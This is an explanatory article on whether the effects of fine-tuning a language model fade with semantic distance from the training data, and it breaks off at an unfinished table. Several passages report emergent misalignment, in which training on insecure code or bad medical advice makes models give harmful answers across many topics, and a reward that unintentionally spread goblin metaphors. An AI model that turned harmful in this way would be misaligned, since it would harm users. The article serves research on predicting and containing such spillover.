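# Semantic distance and transfer in fine-tuned language models

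## What it would mean for transfer to fall with distance

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large, general body of text. Developers use it to give a model a new fact, skill or manner, usually with examples that cover one narrow topic. The effects often reach beyond that topic. A natural guess is that they fade with distance, so that answers change most for questions close in meaning to the training examples and very little for remote ones. Most experiments that test this guess directly date from 2026, and many are reported in preprints.

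A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers from which it computes the next word. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want, and training adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this takes by freezing the original parameters and training only a small set of added ones, called adapters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more frequent, so developers don't have to write out correct answers.

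OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors containing goblins and gremlins. The company applied the reward only when that personality was on, yet mentions of the creatures grew during training by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. They remained far rarer in those responses. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as other responses. The habit therefore transferred almost completely if transfer is measured by proportional growth, but only slightly if it is measured by the number of goblin mentions.

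Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on sentences stating that robins have sesamoid bones, then asks it about sparrows, whales and chairs. The example comes from studies of human reasoning, in which people told this about robins readily extend it to sparrows but hesitate over whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to introduce its work on language models. The training target is whatever the fine-tuning examples demonstrate, in this case the fact about robins. Transfer is any change in the model's behaviour on something absent from those examples, and it counts as spillover if nobody intended it. Questions about robins are in-domain, even when reworded, while those about sparrows, whales and chairs are out-of-domain.

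The sequence robin, sparrow, whale, chair is a relation axis, meaning an ordering of test concepts by how close they are to the training target in one stated respect. Here the target is robin and the respect is shared category: a sparrow is another bird, a whale is another animal, and a chair is only another object. A different respect gives a different order. If every training example was a yes-or-no question, then a yes-or-no question about chairs is closer to the training data in format than a request for an essay on sparrows.

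Plotting the amount of transfer against position on such an axis gives a generalisation gradient. The term comes from the psychology of learning. *Is Generalization General?* (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026) describes how learned responses to new stimuli typically weaken as the stimuli grow less like the familiar ones.

Developers cannot test every concept that a training run might affect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, concede that with hand-picked test topics they "only catch shifts we thought to look for". If semantic distance predicted how much a concept would change, developers could start with the concepts closest to the training data and would have a defensible point at which to stop testing.

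### Order, shape and prediction

"Transfer falls with distance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others.

The claim that transfer falls with distance can be a claim about order, such as that the effect is larger for sparrows than for whales, and larger for whales than for chairs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* makes this kind of claim when it reports that ideological shifts "diminish with semantic distance." The effect is larger on direct political questions than on broader questions of worldview, but the finding leaves open how steeply it drops between them.

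The claim that transfer falls with distance can also mean that it decays smoothly, falling steadily without jumps, plateaus or rises. Suppose instead that the model has in effect learned that birds have sesamoid bones. It will then attribute them to sparrows, owls and ostriches at about the same high rate, and to bats and whales hardly at all. The ordering by distance still holds, but transfer drops sharply at the edge of the bird category. A developer who finds that edge can treat everything past it as safe. With smooth decay there is no such edge, and some effect of the training may turn up on subjects far from the training data.

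A gradient also does not have to fall with distance. In the human experiments that Lee and colleagues review, participants learn that one grey square leads to an outcome and a slightly lighter one does not. Some then respond most strongly to squares like the one that led to the outcome. Others learn the relation "darker means more" and respond most strongly to the darkest square on the scale, which they never saw in training. Both patterns can occur in the same experimental condition.

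The claim about prediction is that a distance computed before training predicts what training will do. This is stronger than a claim about order, because an order is easy to find in hindsight. Someone who learns that the model now attributes the bones to bats but not to penguins can propose an axis, perhaps small things that fly, on which bats are closer to robins. A prediction requires choosing the axis before seeing the result. Predictions also vary in precision, and predicting that sparrows will change more than whales is easier than predicting by how much.

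Researchers can even predict how a fine-tuned model will behave without measuring distance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used a model's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input, on the test prompts alone. Activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well-behaved the model's answers to those prompts would be afterwards. Such a prediction may draw on features that make a prompt easy to answer badly whatever the training data. Crediting distance requires showing that the relation between prompt and training data improves the prediction.

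### What a rank correlation can show

Much of the evidence consists of rank correlations, usually Spearman's. To calculate one, researchers rank the distances and the transfer rates separately and then correlate the two sets of ranks, which ignores how large the differences between values are. The result ranges from -1, where transfer always falls as distance increases, to 1, where it always rises.

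The figures below are invented. Each row gives the percentage of answers showing the trained property at five rising distances from the training target.

| Pattern | Transfer at distances 1 to 5 (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 80, 50, 30, 18, 11 | -1 |
| Step | 80, 79, 78, 5, 4 | -1 |
| Very slight fall | 42, 41, 40, 39, 38 | -1 |
| Flat, with noise | 40, 43, 41, 39, 42 | 0 |
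| Fall, then rise | 80, 50, 20, 10, 30 | -0.7 |

In the top row, the rates decay smoothly, each about three-fifths of the one before. The step series has the same perfect rank correlation, although nearly all of its decline happens between the third and fourth concepts. So does a series that loses four points in total, a decline that no developer would care about. For a series of five identical values, the rank correlation would be undefined because all the values are tied.

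In the last row, transfer triples between the fourth and fifth concepts, yet the row still scores -0.7. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar value for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow topic makes a model harmful across many. It found an average rank correlation of -0.73 between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the model's answers. This is good evidence that harmfulness tends to fall with distance, but either a noisy, steady decline or a decline that turns upwards at the far end would produce such a number.

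The ordinary (Pearson) correlation does use the sizes of the changes, and Li and colleagues report that as well, at -0.718. On the invented figures, with distances of 1 to 5, the gradual fall has a correlation of about -0.97 and the step about -0.88. With real, noisy data, that difference is too small to distinguish the two patterns, so one has to look at the curve.

Even the curve can mislead, because its shape depends on how the distances are spaced. Suppose the five concepts in the step series lie at distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.86. Transfer then falls by exactly one point for every hundredth of distance, and the apparent cliff is a straight line with no concepts tested between 0.12 and 0.85. Any claim about the curve's shape therefore depends on the distance scale as well as on transfer.

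Averaging can create the opposite illusion, making abrupt drops look gradual. If transfer drops from 80 to 5 after the second concept in one training run, after the third in another and after the fourth in a last one, the averages are 80, 80, 55, 30 and 5. They fall fairly gradually, although transfer doesn't fall that way in any of the runs. Li and colleagues sorted their test prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and used the mean score of each group. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but transfer may fall more abruptly across individual prompts than across the group means.

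### What a fair test needs

Testing the shape of the decline requires several graded distances with no large gaps between them. Two levels can only establish order, and the studies closest to the robin example provide only two. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) taught three older language models sentences such as "a robin can dax", using an invented verb so that the models would have no prior associations with it. They then measured the probability the models assigned to other animals being able to dax, which was higher for other birds than for other kinds of animal. The study compared animals inside and outside the category, and all the test concepts were animals, so nothing in it corresponds to the chair. Sobotka and colleagues built a family tree of eight invented entities with three levels of branching, which could have given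 a gradient with more points. However, their measure of behaviour compares only an entity's nearest relative with an average over entities from outside that closest category.

Researchers also have to choose the distance measure before they see the results. A measure based on a model's activations depends on many choices, such as which layer to read, at which word of the prompt, and with what formula. Trying every option and keeping the best one exaggerates the correlation. Li and colleagues computed their distances from the model before fine-tuning, as prediction requires, but their figure of -0.73 comes from the layer with the strongest correlation. Their layer-by-layer results show a negative relation across many layers, so selecting the layer this way probably inflated the number but did not create the effect. A stricter procedure would choose the layer using some models and test it on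 others.

The cost of being strict can be considerable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fitted lines relating a model's rate of unsafe answers in the training domain to its rate in another. Fitted to all five of their models at once, the lines accounted for at least 90% of the variation in every pair of domains. When the researchers left one model out and used the rest to predict it, the median fell to 67%. (Their predictor is the in-domain rate after training, so this is a different kind of forecast from one based on distance. The gap between fitting and forecasting is the same problem.)

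Answers may also line up by distance because of what the model did before fine-tuning. It may already have attributed sesamoid bones to sparrows more often than to chairs, in which case the pattern will appear even if training changed nothing outside the robins. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning checks for this. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the models gave a correlation of only -0.067 before fine-tuning, so the pattern does come from the fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues score the probability after the update without subtracting the probability before it, but they repeated the procedure with six animal categories and eight invented properties, so that birds were the near category in some trials and among the distant ones in others.

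A model that has not been fine-tuned is sometimes too weak a comparison, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the researchers trained one model to favour coastal teams and another to favour southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The two mostly gave similar political answers. This similarity cannot be due to which teams they favoured, but it might come from practice in stating preferences of any kind. Adding a model fine-tuned on neutral content helps separate the effect of particular content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Graham and colleagues trained models on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant, and added a model trained on balanced answers. They also included test topics on which they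 expected no shift. Sobotka and colleagues went further and edited the training text itself. When they removed the shared properties that made some of their invented entities related, the difference between near and far entities disappeared.

Finally, training runs have to be compared at equal in-domain learning. Suppose one run leaves the model attributing the bones to robins in 95% of answers and to sparrows in 60%, while a shorter run leaves it at 60% for robins and 25% for sparrows. The shorter run's lower figure for sparrows may reflect weaker learning of the new fact rather than better containment. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) reduced transfer mainly by weakening in-domain learning. Misra and colleagues avoided this problem by training each model until it got every taught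 sentence right. The problem does not arise within a single run, because sparrows, whales and chairs are all tested on the same model. It does arise when a study measures transfer to whales while varying the training target, say from robins to bats to dolphins. If the model learned the dolphin fact best, its answers about whales will change most after dolphin training for a reason unrelated to distance.

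## How distance between concepts is measured

The claim that transfer falls with distance requires a way to measure the distance between concepts, such as "whale" and "robin". Researchers have used taxonomies, people's similarity ratings and the model's internal values. These measures can differ on which of two concepts is closer to a third.

### Trees and ratings

The simplest measure counts steps in a taxonomy, a tree with broad categories near the root and specific concepts at the tips. The distance between two concepts is the number of steps from one up to the closest category they share, then down to the other. If robins and sparrows are both directly under "bird", they are two steps apart. The same measure works in a knowledge graph, which links concepts by relations such as "is part of" or "lives in". If several paths connect two concepts in a graph, the shortest one gives the distance.

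In Sobotka and colleagues' invented tree, every branching point splits in two, so any two of the eight entities are two, four or six steps apart. The researchers gave each branching point two properties that everything below it inherits, so each step up the tree removes the same number of shared properties. Real taxonomies are less regular. One step up may add a few nearly identical finches, and the next every other bird. Step counts are therefore better for ranking concepts by distance than for judging the shape of the curve that relates distance to transfer.

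People can also rate pairs of words, but the ratings depend on whether they are asked about similarity or relatedness. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) contrasts two standard collections of rated pairs. SimLex-999 covers similarity, such as that between coffee and tea, while MEN covers relatedness, which would also link coffee to cups. For the fact about sesamoid bones, similarity seems the right measure, since we wouldn't expect a cup to share the properties of coffee. For a model trained on bad medical advice, relatedness may be better, because pills and insurance forms are dissimilar but come up in the same conversations.

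A language model can supply ratings more cheaply than people can, but its ratings have the same ambiguity and may depend on how the request is worded. Both methods also require a term for each concept. One of the training sets that Li and colleagues used consists of about 6,000 coding exercises with insecure solutions, and there is no single word for these that raters could compare with "sparrow".

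### From text to vectors

Embedding models get round this by turning whole texts into vectors, lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows. Developers train them so that texts with similar meanings get arrows pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity expresses how well two arrows u and v agree:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

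Comparing text embeddings takes little compute and works on any text. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), for example, uses a small embedding model to find the three closest matches for each of its story-writing prompts. It also warns that two prompts can be similar in meaning without setting the same task.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves of the benchmark. When they instead fine-tuned on the texts in a training corpus with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark, accuracy barely changed. So even the nearest available texts may not produce transfer. This doesn't show that embedding distance is useless, because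 the closest texts in a corpus may still not be very close.

*One Word Is Not Enough* reports that an embedding model with 8 billion parameters did poorly on single words, while one with 110 million did well. Most models did best when the word was preceded by an instruction to represent the semantic concept. Embedding words like "robin" and "sparrow" on their own could therefore give a different ordering of distances than embedding them in a sentence.

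The embedding model is also usually not the model that the developer is about to train, and the two may organise concepts differently. Activation distance uses vectors from the model that will undergo the training. At each layer, a language model computes an activation vector for every token, a word or piece of a word, in its input. Li and colleagues ran each model on the training prompts before fine-tuning it and averaged the activation vectors from one layer. This average is the centroid of the training data. If h(x) is the activation vector of prompt x and there are n training prompts, the centroid c and the distance d of a test prompt from it are

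$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i),\qquad d(x)=1-\cos\bigl(h(x),c\bigr)$$

A two-dimensional example shows how the centroid behaves, although real activation vectors have thousands of entries. Suppose the training prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A test prompt identical to the first training prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the centroid, so its distance from the centroid is 0.29. A test prompt at (0.71, 0.71) matches neither training prompt, but it points in the same direction as the centroid, so its distance is 0. If we instead measure distance to the nearest training prompt, the first test prompt is at distance 0 and the second is at 0.29.

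| Test prompt | Cosine distance to centroid | Cosine distance to nearest training prompt | Average cosine distance to training prompts | Straight-line distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 6.36 |

A centroid represents the training data as a single point, which is reasonable for thousands of similar questions about medicine. But if a developer trains on both medicine and tax law, the centroid may fall in a region that contains neither, and a prompt copied from the training data can count as further away than a prompt about something else. Averaging the distances to all the training prompts doesn't help, because it ranks prompts in the same order as the centroid does when the training vectors have equal lengths. Distance to the nearest training prompt works better for mixed data,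 but a single stray example then makes every prompt around it count as close to the training data.

Another limitation of activation distance is that it ignores the responses when researchers measure it at the end of the prompt. Sound and dangerous medical advice therefore have the same centroid if they answer the same questions. The distance may help predict where behaviour will change, but not what the change will be.

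A large activation distance does not always reflect a large difference in meaning. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) rewrote each of 1,400 sentences in many ways. Some rewrites changed the style but kept the meaning, such as making the sentence formal or passive. Others changed the meaning, such as swapping an entity or adding a negation. Along randomly chosen directions in the activation space of seven models, the changes in meaning produced only 0.57 to 0.86 times as much squared movement as the changes in style. Ahtesham and Zhong could train a set of directions on which meaning counted for more than style in every model, so the activations do contain information about meaning, but plain distance mixes it with much other information.

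When Li and colleagues reworded the same eight questions or added random tokens to the end, distance from the centroid hardly predicted which versions would draw harmful answers, with correlations between -0.23 and 0.07. Any link between activation distance and harmful answers across different questions therefore does not extend to small differences between versions of the same question.

### Contexts, whole tasks and gradients

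Sometimes researchers want to compare contexts instead of topics. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, such as one telling the model to be playful. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran the same 10,000 web texts under different system prompts and averaged the activation vectors at the final input token. For system prompt s, layer ℓ and N texts, the average is

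$$\mu_\ell(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_\ell(s,x_i)$$

The distance between two system prompts is the cosine distance between their averages, itself averaged over a band of layers L:

$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(\mu_\ell(s),\mu_\ell(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

Since the texts are the same in both cases, any difference between the averages must come from the system prompts. Zhao and colleagues compare each training context with the model's default, in which the developer adds no system prompt. This gives one number per training run, which measures how unusual the training context is. A correlation with this number is evidence about how widely a behaviour spreads. It does not test the gradient along any relation axis, because the number does not measure how far each test context is from the training context.

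Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations that a model uses for two whole tasks. Suppose a model handles the same hundred cities in two tasks, one about distances and one about directions. For each task, researchers draw up a table of how similar every city's activation vector is to every other city's, after subtracting the average vector. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each read as one long list of numbers. In the usual linear version, X and Y hold the centred activation vectors for the two tasks, one row per city:

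$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The double bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA measures similarity rather than distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more alike. It stays at 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other, even though the cosine distance between individual vectors could be large. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning* uses CKA in such a setting to help explain why what a model learns about invented cities in one task carries over to only some other tasks. Because CKA gives a single score for each pair of tasks, it cannot be used to identify which city will be affected.

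Gradients are the measure most closely tied to training. The gradient of an output lists how much that output would change if each parameter increased slightly. Fine-tuning on one example moves the parameters along that example's gradient. To a first approximation, the output for another prompt then changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients.

In a model with only two parameters, training on a single example with the gradient (1, 0) doesn't change the model's output for a prompt with the gradient (0, 1), however similar the two texts are. The output for a prompt with the gradient (0.71, 0.71) changes by 0.71 for every unit that the parameters move.

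Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, build on this to define tangent-space overlap, which relates a whole training set to a whole collection of test inputs. The tangent space, T, contains every parameter change that one can make by combining the gradients of the training examples. For each such change v of length one, they take the average squared effect on the test outputs. The overlap, γ, comes from the smallest of these averages:

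$$\gamma^2=\min_{v\in T,\ \lVert v\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lVert J_x v\rVert^2\bigr]$$

Here J_x is the gradient at test input x (for a model with several outputs, a table of gradients), and E is the average over test inputs. In the two-parameter model, training can move the parameters only along the direction (1, 0). The squared effects of this direction on the two prompts are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so the overlap is 0.5.

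Overlap takes the smallest average, so it is high only if every direction available to training changes the test outputs. This lets Awasthi and colleagues prove a minimum amount of spillover, although the guarantee weakens as the training set grows. In their experiments, distance between inputs failed to predict spillover. Those experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, whose inputs are not the activations of a language model, so the result may not apply to most of the measures above. Gradients also take a lot of compute and memory, since each has as many entries as the model has parameters.

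### Choices that change the result

Different layers represent different things, so the choice of layer affects the measurement. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told a model that it loved one of 28 animals, then measured how far its activations lay along a direction running from "tiny" to "huge". The correlation between this position and the logarithm of the animal's body weight was 0.74 at layer 10, 0.30 at layer 18, about 0.7 between layers 23 and 35, and 0.51 at the last layer. Someone who measured only layer 18 would conclude that the model hardly distinguished the animals by size.

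Sobotka and colleagues chose a layer based on earlier research, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over several layers. Both approaches are easier to defend than picking the layer that gives the strongest result.

Token position also matters. The vector at the last token of a prompt can include information from all the tokens before it, which makes it a natural summary, but it also depends on how the prompt ends. Averaging over the tokens of a response reduces that dependence, though the vector then reflects the answer as well as the question. Li and colleagues switched to averaging when they added random tokens to the ends of their prompts.

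Activations also tend to share a direction, and a large component along it can hide the difference between two concepts. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), which are at the maximum cosine distance of 2.

Kim and Choi measured how an instruction to love something shifted a model's activations. The shifts for different animals or emotions had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.96. Most of each shift came from having any target at all, and instructions to love, hate or merely think about something produced similar shifts. To isolate what was specific to one target, they subtracted the shift for another. Subtracting a common component is usually sensible, but if that component is an average, the result depends on which concepts are averaged. Robins and sparrows will look further apart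 in a comparison set of only birds than in one that includes chairs.

The choice between cosine and straight-line distance can reverse the sign of a finding. In the table above, (5, 5) points the same way as the centroid but is far from it in a straight line because the vector is long. Li and colleagues found this reversal in Gemma 3, a Google model, after training it on insecure code. Its activation vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but differed widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly tracked length. Harmfulness fell as cosine distance increased but rose as straight-line distance increased. The reversal did not occur when they trained the same model on bad medical advice.

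### Direction and the mixing of axes

A distance is symmetric by definition, so robin is as far from penguin as penguin is from robin, but transfer can be asymmetric. For example, a model might extend a fact about robins to penguins but treat a fact about penguins as specific to penguins. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) study models that pick up a favourite colour, animal or city from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They find that transfer between two such traits is generally unequal in the two directions. A symmetric measure cannot account for that inequality, even if it predicts the average of the two directions well.

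One remedy is to use a different vector for each role. Zhao and Zhong take one vector from the shift in activations that an instruction to love emerald causes in the model producing the training data. They find the other by searching for the activation change that makes a model answer "green" when asked for its favourite colour. The cosine between emerald's instruction vector and green's answer vector can differ from the cosine between green's instruction vector and emerald's answer vector.

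Distance to a centroid can also change when the training target and the test concept are swapped. Suppose the robin prompts are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the only sparrow prompt is (0.71, 0.71). The sparrow prompt is at distance 0 from the robin centroid, but each robin prompt is at distance 0.29 from the sparrow centroid. This difference comes from how spread out the two sets of prompts are, so it is no reason to expect more transfer in one direction.

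Two concepts can also be close on one relation axis and far apart on another. Li and colleagues rewrote a set of medical questions and answers as programming exercises without altering the advice. The two versions are close in topic but far apart in format, and they were also far apart in the model's activation space. In three of the team's four training sets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer tended to be closer to the centroid. Activation distance combines topic, format and openness in unknown proportions, so a correlation between distance and transfer cannot by itself show which of them is responsible. A taxonomy avoids this problem by specifying how concepts are related, but the specified relation may make no difference to the model.

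### Before and after training

To predict transfer, a developer needs a distance measure that is available before fine-tuning. Steps in a taxonomy, ratings and text embeddings can all be used, as can activations, CKA scores and gradients from the model before it is fine-tuned. Calculations on the fine-tuned model come too late for a prediction, and they may show concepts as close because training changed their activations together. A correlation between this closeness and transfer can help explain what happened, but it arises partly because the same training affected both.

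Sobotka and colleagues grouped the activation vectors of their invented entities by similarity and compared the groups with the tree used to write the training text. In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the grouping matched the tree perfectly after training. It did not before training, as expected for made-up words the model had never encountered. Distances from the trained model would have looked like an excellent predictor of which entities shared properties, but they were available only after the training whose results they were meant to predict.

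Kim and Choi fine-tuned two models to name a particular favourite animal, then measured how much more probable the start of the animal's name had become in 29 contexts absent from the training data. The increase was roughly 8,000-fold in a context about a feared animal and about 15-fold after "The capital of France is". Ranking the contexts by their similarity to the training context, calculated on the original model, closely matched the ranking of these increases, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. However, the similarity measure is based on Kim and Choi's account of how fine-tuning had altered neurons in the late layers, so models that were already fine-tuned probably informed its design. Applying the measure unchanged to a new kind of behaviour would be a stricter test.

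Measures taken after training are still useful. For example, the in-domain rate that Mukherjee and colleagues rely on can save a developer some testing, but only once the model has been trained.

When training runs in several stages, the distance has to be measured immediately before the stage in question, because earlier stages can change it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond under a playful system prompt as it would with no system prompt, and the distance between those two contexts fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. A developer who relied on the older figure when about to teach that model something new under the playful prompt would be badly misled.

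## Why theory expects a decline, and when it does not

A psychological theory of generalisation gradients, decades older than language model fine-tuning, predicts that generalisation declines smoothly with distance. The prediction follows from what a learner can reasonably infer from one example. The mathematics of gradient descent, which describes how training changes a model's parameters, predicts a decline only for some kinds of distance.

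### Regions of unknown size

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) reported that the probability of extending a learned response to a new stimulus falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the original. He also derived this curve from an argument about what the learner does not know.

Imagine all animals arranged along a line by similarity, with the robin at zero. A learner hears that robins have sesamoid bones and assumes that the animals with these bones occupy one unbroken stretch of the line. The learner knows that the stretch includes the robin, but not how long it is or where it begins.

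Suppose the stretch is 4 units long. It could then begin anywhere from 4 units left of the robin to the robin itself. If every starting point is equally likely, the chance that the stretch includes an animal 1 unit to the right of the robin is 3/4, because it excludes the animal only if it begins in the leftmost quarter of that range. For a stretch of length s and an animal at distance d, the chance is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s.

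Since the length is in fact unknown, the learner averages this chance over all possible lengths, weighting each by its plausibility. If p(s) is the density of the learner's beliefs about length, the chance that an animal at distance d has the bones is

$$g(d)=\int_d^{\infty}p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

The exponential law follows exactly from the density p(s) = m²s·exp(−ms), which gives little weight to very short or very long stretches and has an average length of 2/m:

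$$g(d)=\int_d^{\infty}m^2s\,e^{-ms}\,ds-d\int_d^{\infty}m^2e^{-ms}\,ds=(1+md)e^{-md}-md\,e^{-md}=e^{-md}$$

The first integral is the probability that the stretch is longer than d. The second subtracts the probability that it is long enough but lies too far to the other side. With m = 1, the learner gives a 61% chance to an animal half a unit away, 37% at one unit and 14% at two.

Other densities give other curves, but none gives a curve that starts flat and steepens later, because the second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which cannot be negative. Even a learner who knew that the length was exactly 4 would produce a straight line reaching zero at 4 units, not a sudden drop. A sudden drop requires the learner to know where the stretch ends, as a person would if they already thought of "bird" as the relevant group.

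Shepard and Kannappan predict that the gradient changes from an exponential curve towards the actual probabilities as a learner finds more stimuli that do or do not have the consequence. So the exponential curve describes a learner who has seen one example and knows almost nothing else. A pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about birds, which is a reason to expect something closer to a step for facts about them.

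Shepard's law is also hard to apply to language models because he constructed his distances from the generalisation data, choosing them so that the probability of generalising is always the same function of distance. This partly builds in a steady decline, and the empirical finding is that the curve is exponential. Nobody builds an activation distance or a text embedding to satisfy that condition, so the law does not imply that transfer will fall steadily with distance on either measure.

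The argument also assumes that the region is unbroken. Someone who learns that 1996 had a certain property would naturally guess 1997 next if the property might be a warm summer, but 2000 or 2004 if it might be hosting the Summer Olympics. The learner still averages over possible groups of years, but the gradient along the calendar now peaks every four years. The kind of property matters for the same reason. People told that cats carry a newly found gene expect it in lions more than in mice, but cats could well have caught a disease from the mice they eat.

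Averaging over groups can also make transfer unequal in the two directions, which no symmetric distance can reproduce. Suppose robins belong to two equally plausible groups (birds and garden animals) and penguins belong to three (birds, swimming animals and Antarctic animals). A fact about robins transfers to penguins with probability 1/2, because one of the two robin groups includes penguins. A fact about penguins transfers to robins with probability 1/3.

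### How further examples change the gradient

Later Bayesian versions of the theory include a rule called the size principle. If the examples are drawn at random from the region, the probability of any particular example is inversely proportional to the region's size. When two regions both contain the examples and one is twice the size of the other, one example favours the smaller region by 2 to 1, and ten favour it by 1,024 to 1.

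For the animals on the line, a second example at exactly the same place multiplies the probability density over the length s by 1/s. After rescaling, the density changes from m²s·exp(−ms) to m·exp(−ms). The average length halves, and the gradient becomes steeper.

| Distance from the robin (m = 1) | Chance after one example (%) | Chance after a second, identical example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 33 |
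| 1 | 37 | 15 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 |

More varied examples have the opposite effect. If the learner hears about robins, penguins and ostriches, every region that contains all of them is large, so generalization declines more gradually outside them.

The narrowing depends on how the examples were chosen. Someone who picks robins first and then checks them for sesamoid bones will find the bones in every robin, whether or not other species have them. Checking more robins therefore gives no evidence about how widely the bones occur in other species. A developer who assembles 6,000 medical questions has likewise chosen the topic in advance. A learner that treated those questions as random draws from everything the new behaviour applies to would conclude that it applies only to medicine, but a learner that knew how the developer had chosen them would not.

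Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues explain the benefit of variety differently in *Category-based induction*. They study what makes arguments such as "grizzly bears love onions, therefore all bears love onions" convincing. According to *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, their model relies on similarity and coverage. Similarity is how close the conclusion is to the nearest example. Coverage is how well the examples represent the smallest category that contains both them and the conclusion. To calculate coverage, one takes each member's similarity to its nearest example and averages over the category. The strength of the argument is a weighted average of similarity and coverage.

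In an invented example, a category contains five birds: robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin and ostrich. Each bird has a similarity of 1 with itself. Robins and sparrows have a similarity of 0.9, penguins and ostriches 0.6, and either small bird with either flightless one 0.3. Eagles have a similarity of 0.5 with the small birds and 0.4 with the flightless ones. As a pair, robins and sparrows have a coverage of 0.62, while robins and penguins have 0.80. An eagle's similarity to the nearest example is 0.5 for both pairs, but the model predicts more transfer to eagles from robins and penguins. If language models behaved like this, distance to the nearest training prompt would miss part of what determines transfer.

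Coverage also makes transfer drop sharply at the edge of a category. The smallest category that contains both robins and whales is animals, and robins represent animals much less well than they represent birds. Transfer to whales therefore drops by more than the loss of similarity alone would explain.

The similarity-coverage model and the size principle make different predictions about adding similar examples. In the similarity-coverage model, another robin or another sparrow cannot weaken a conclusion about eagles, because an extra example from the same category never reduces the similarity between eagles and the closest example. Under the size principle, an extra example does weaken the conclusion if it resembles those already given. Other researchers have used the judgements that Osherson and colleagues collected to argue for Bayesian models, so those data have not settled the dispute.

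There are also models in which repetition increases generalisation. In exemplar models of categorisation, each stored example supports including a new item in the category, and this support falls exponentially with the distance between them. The model sums the support from all the examples, so ten robins support including a sparrow more strongly than one does. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) notes that the leading models of categorisation and of generalisation differ qualitatively, even though the two problems are closely related. Psychological models therefore make opposite predictions about the effect of larger training sets.

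### The cost of a narrow gradient

A developer who wants no spillover might prefer a model in which every concept has a very narrow gradient. In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a model would lose. They consider a system that treats everything within a limited distance as equally similar and everything beyond it as not similar at all.

The system sees two items and then a third, the probe. In the generalisation task it has to say which item is closer to the probe. In the identification task the probe is a copy of one item, and the system has to say which. Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within range of any given one. In identification, the copy is always within range, and the other item is too with probability b. The system then has to guess, so it succeeds with probability

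$$p_I=1-\frac{b}{2}$$

In generalisation, the system is certain to be right when exactly one of the two items is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. Its success rate is

$$p_S=\frac12+b-b^2$$

This is for a space that is equally crowded everywhere. Uneven crowding lowers p_S further.

| Share of the space within range | Generalisation | Identification |
|---|---|---|
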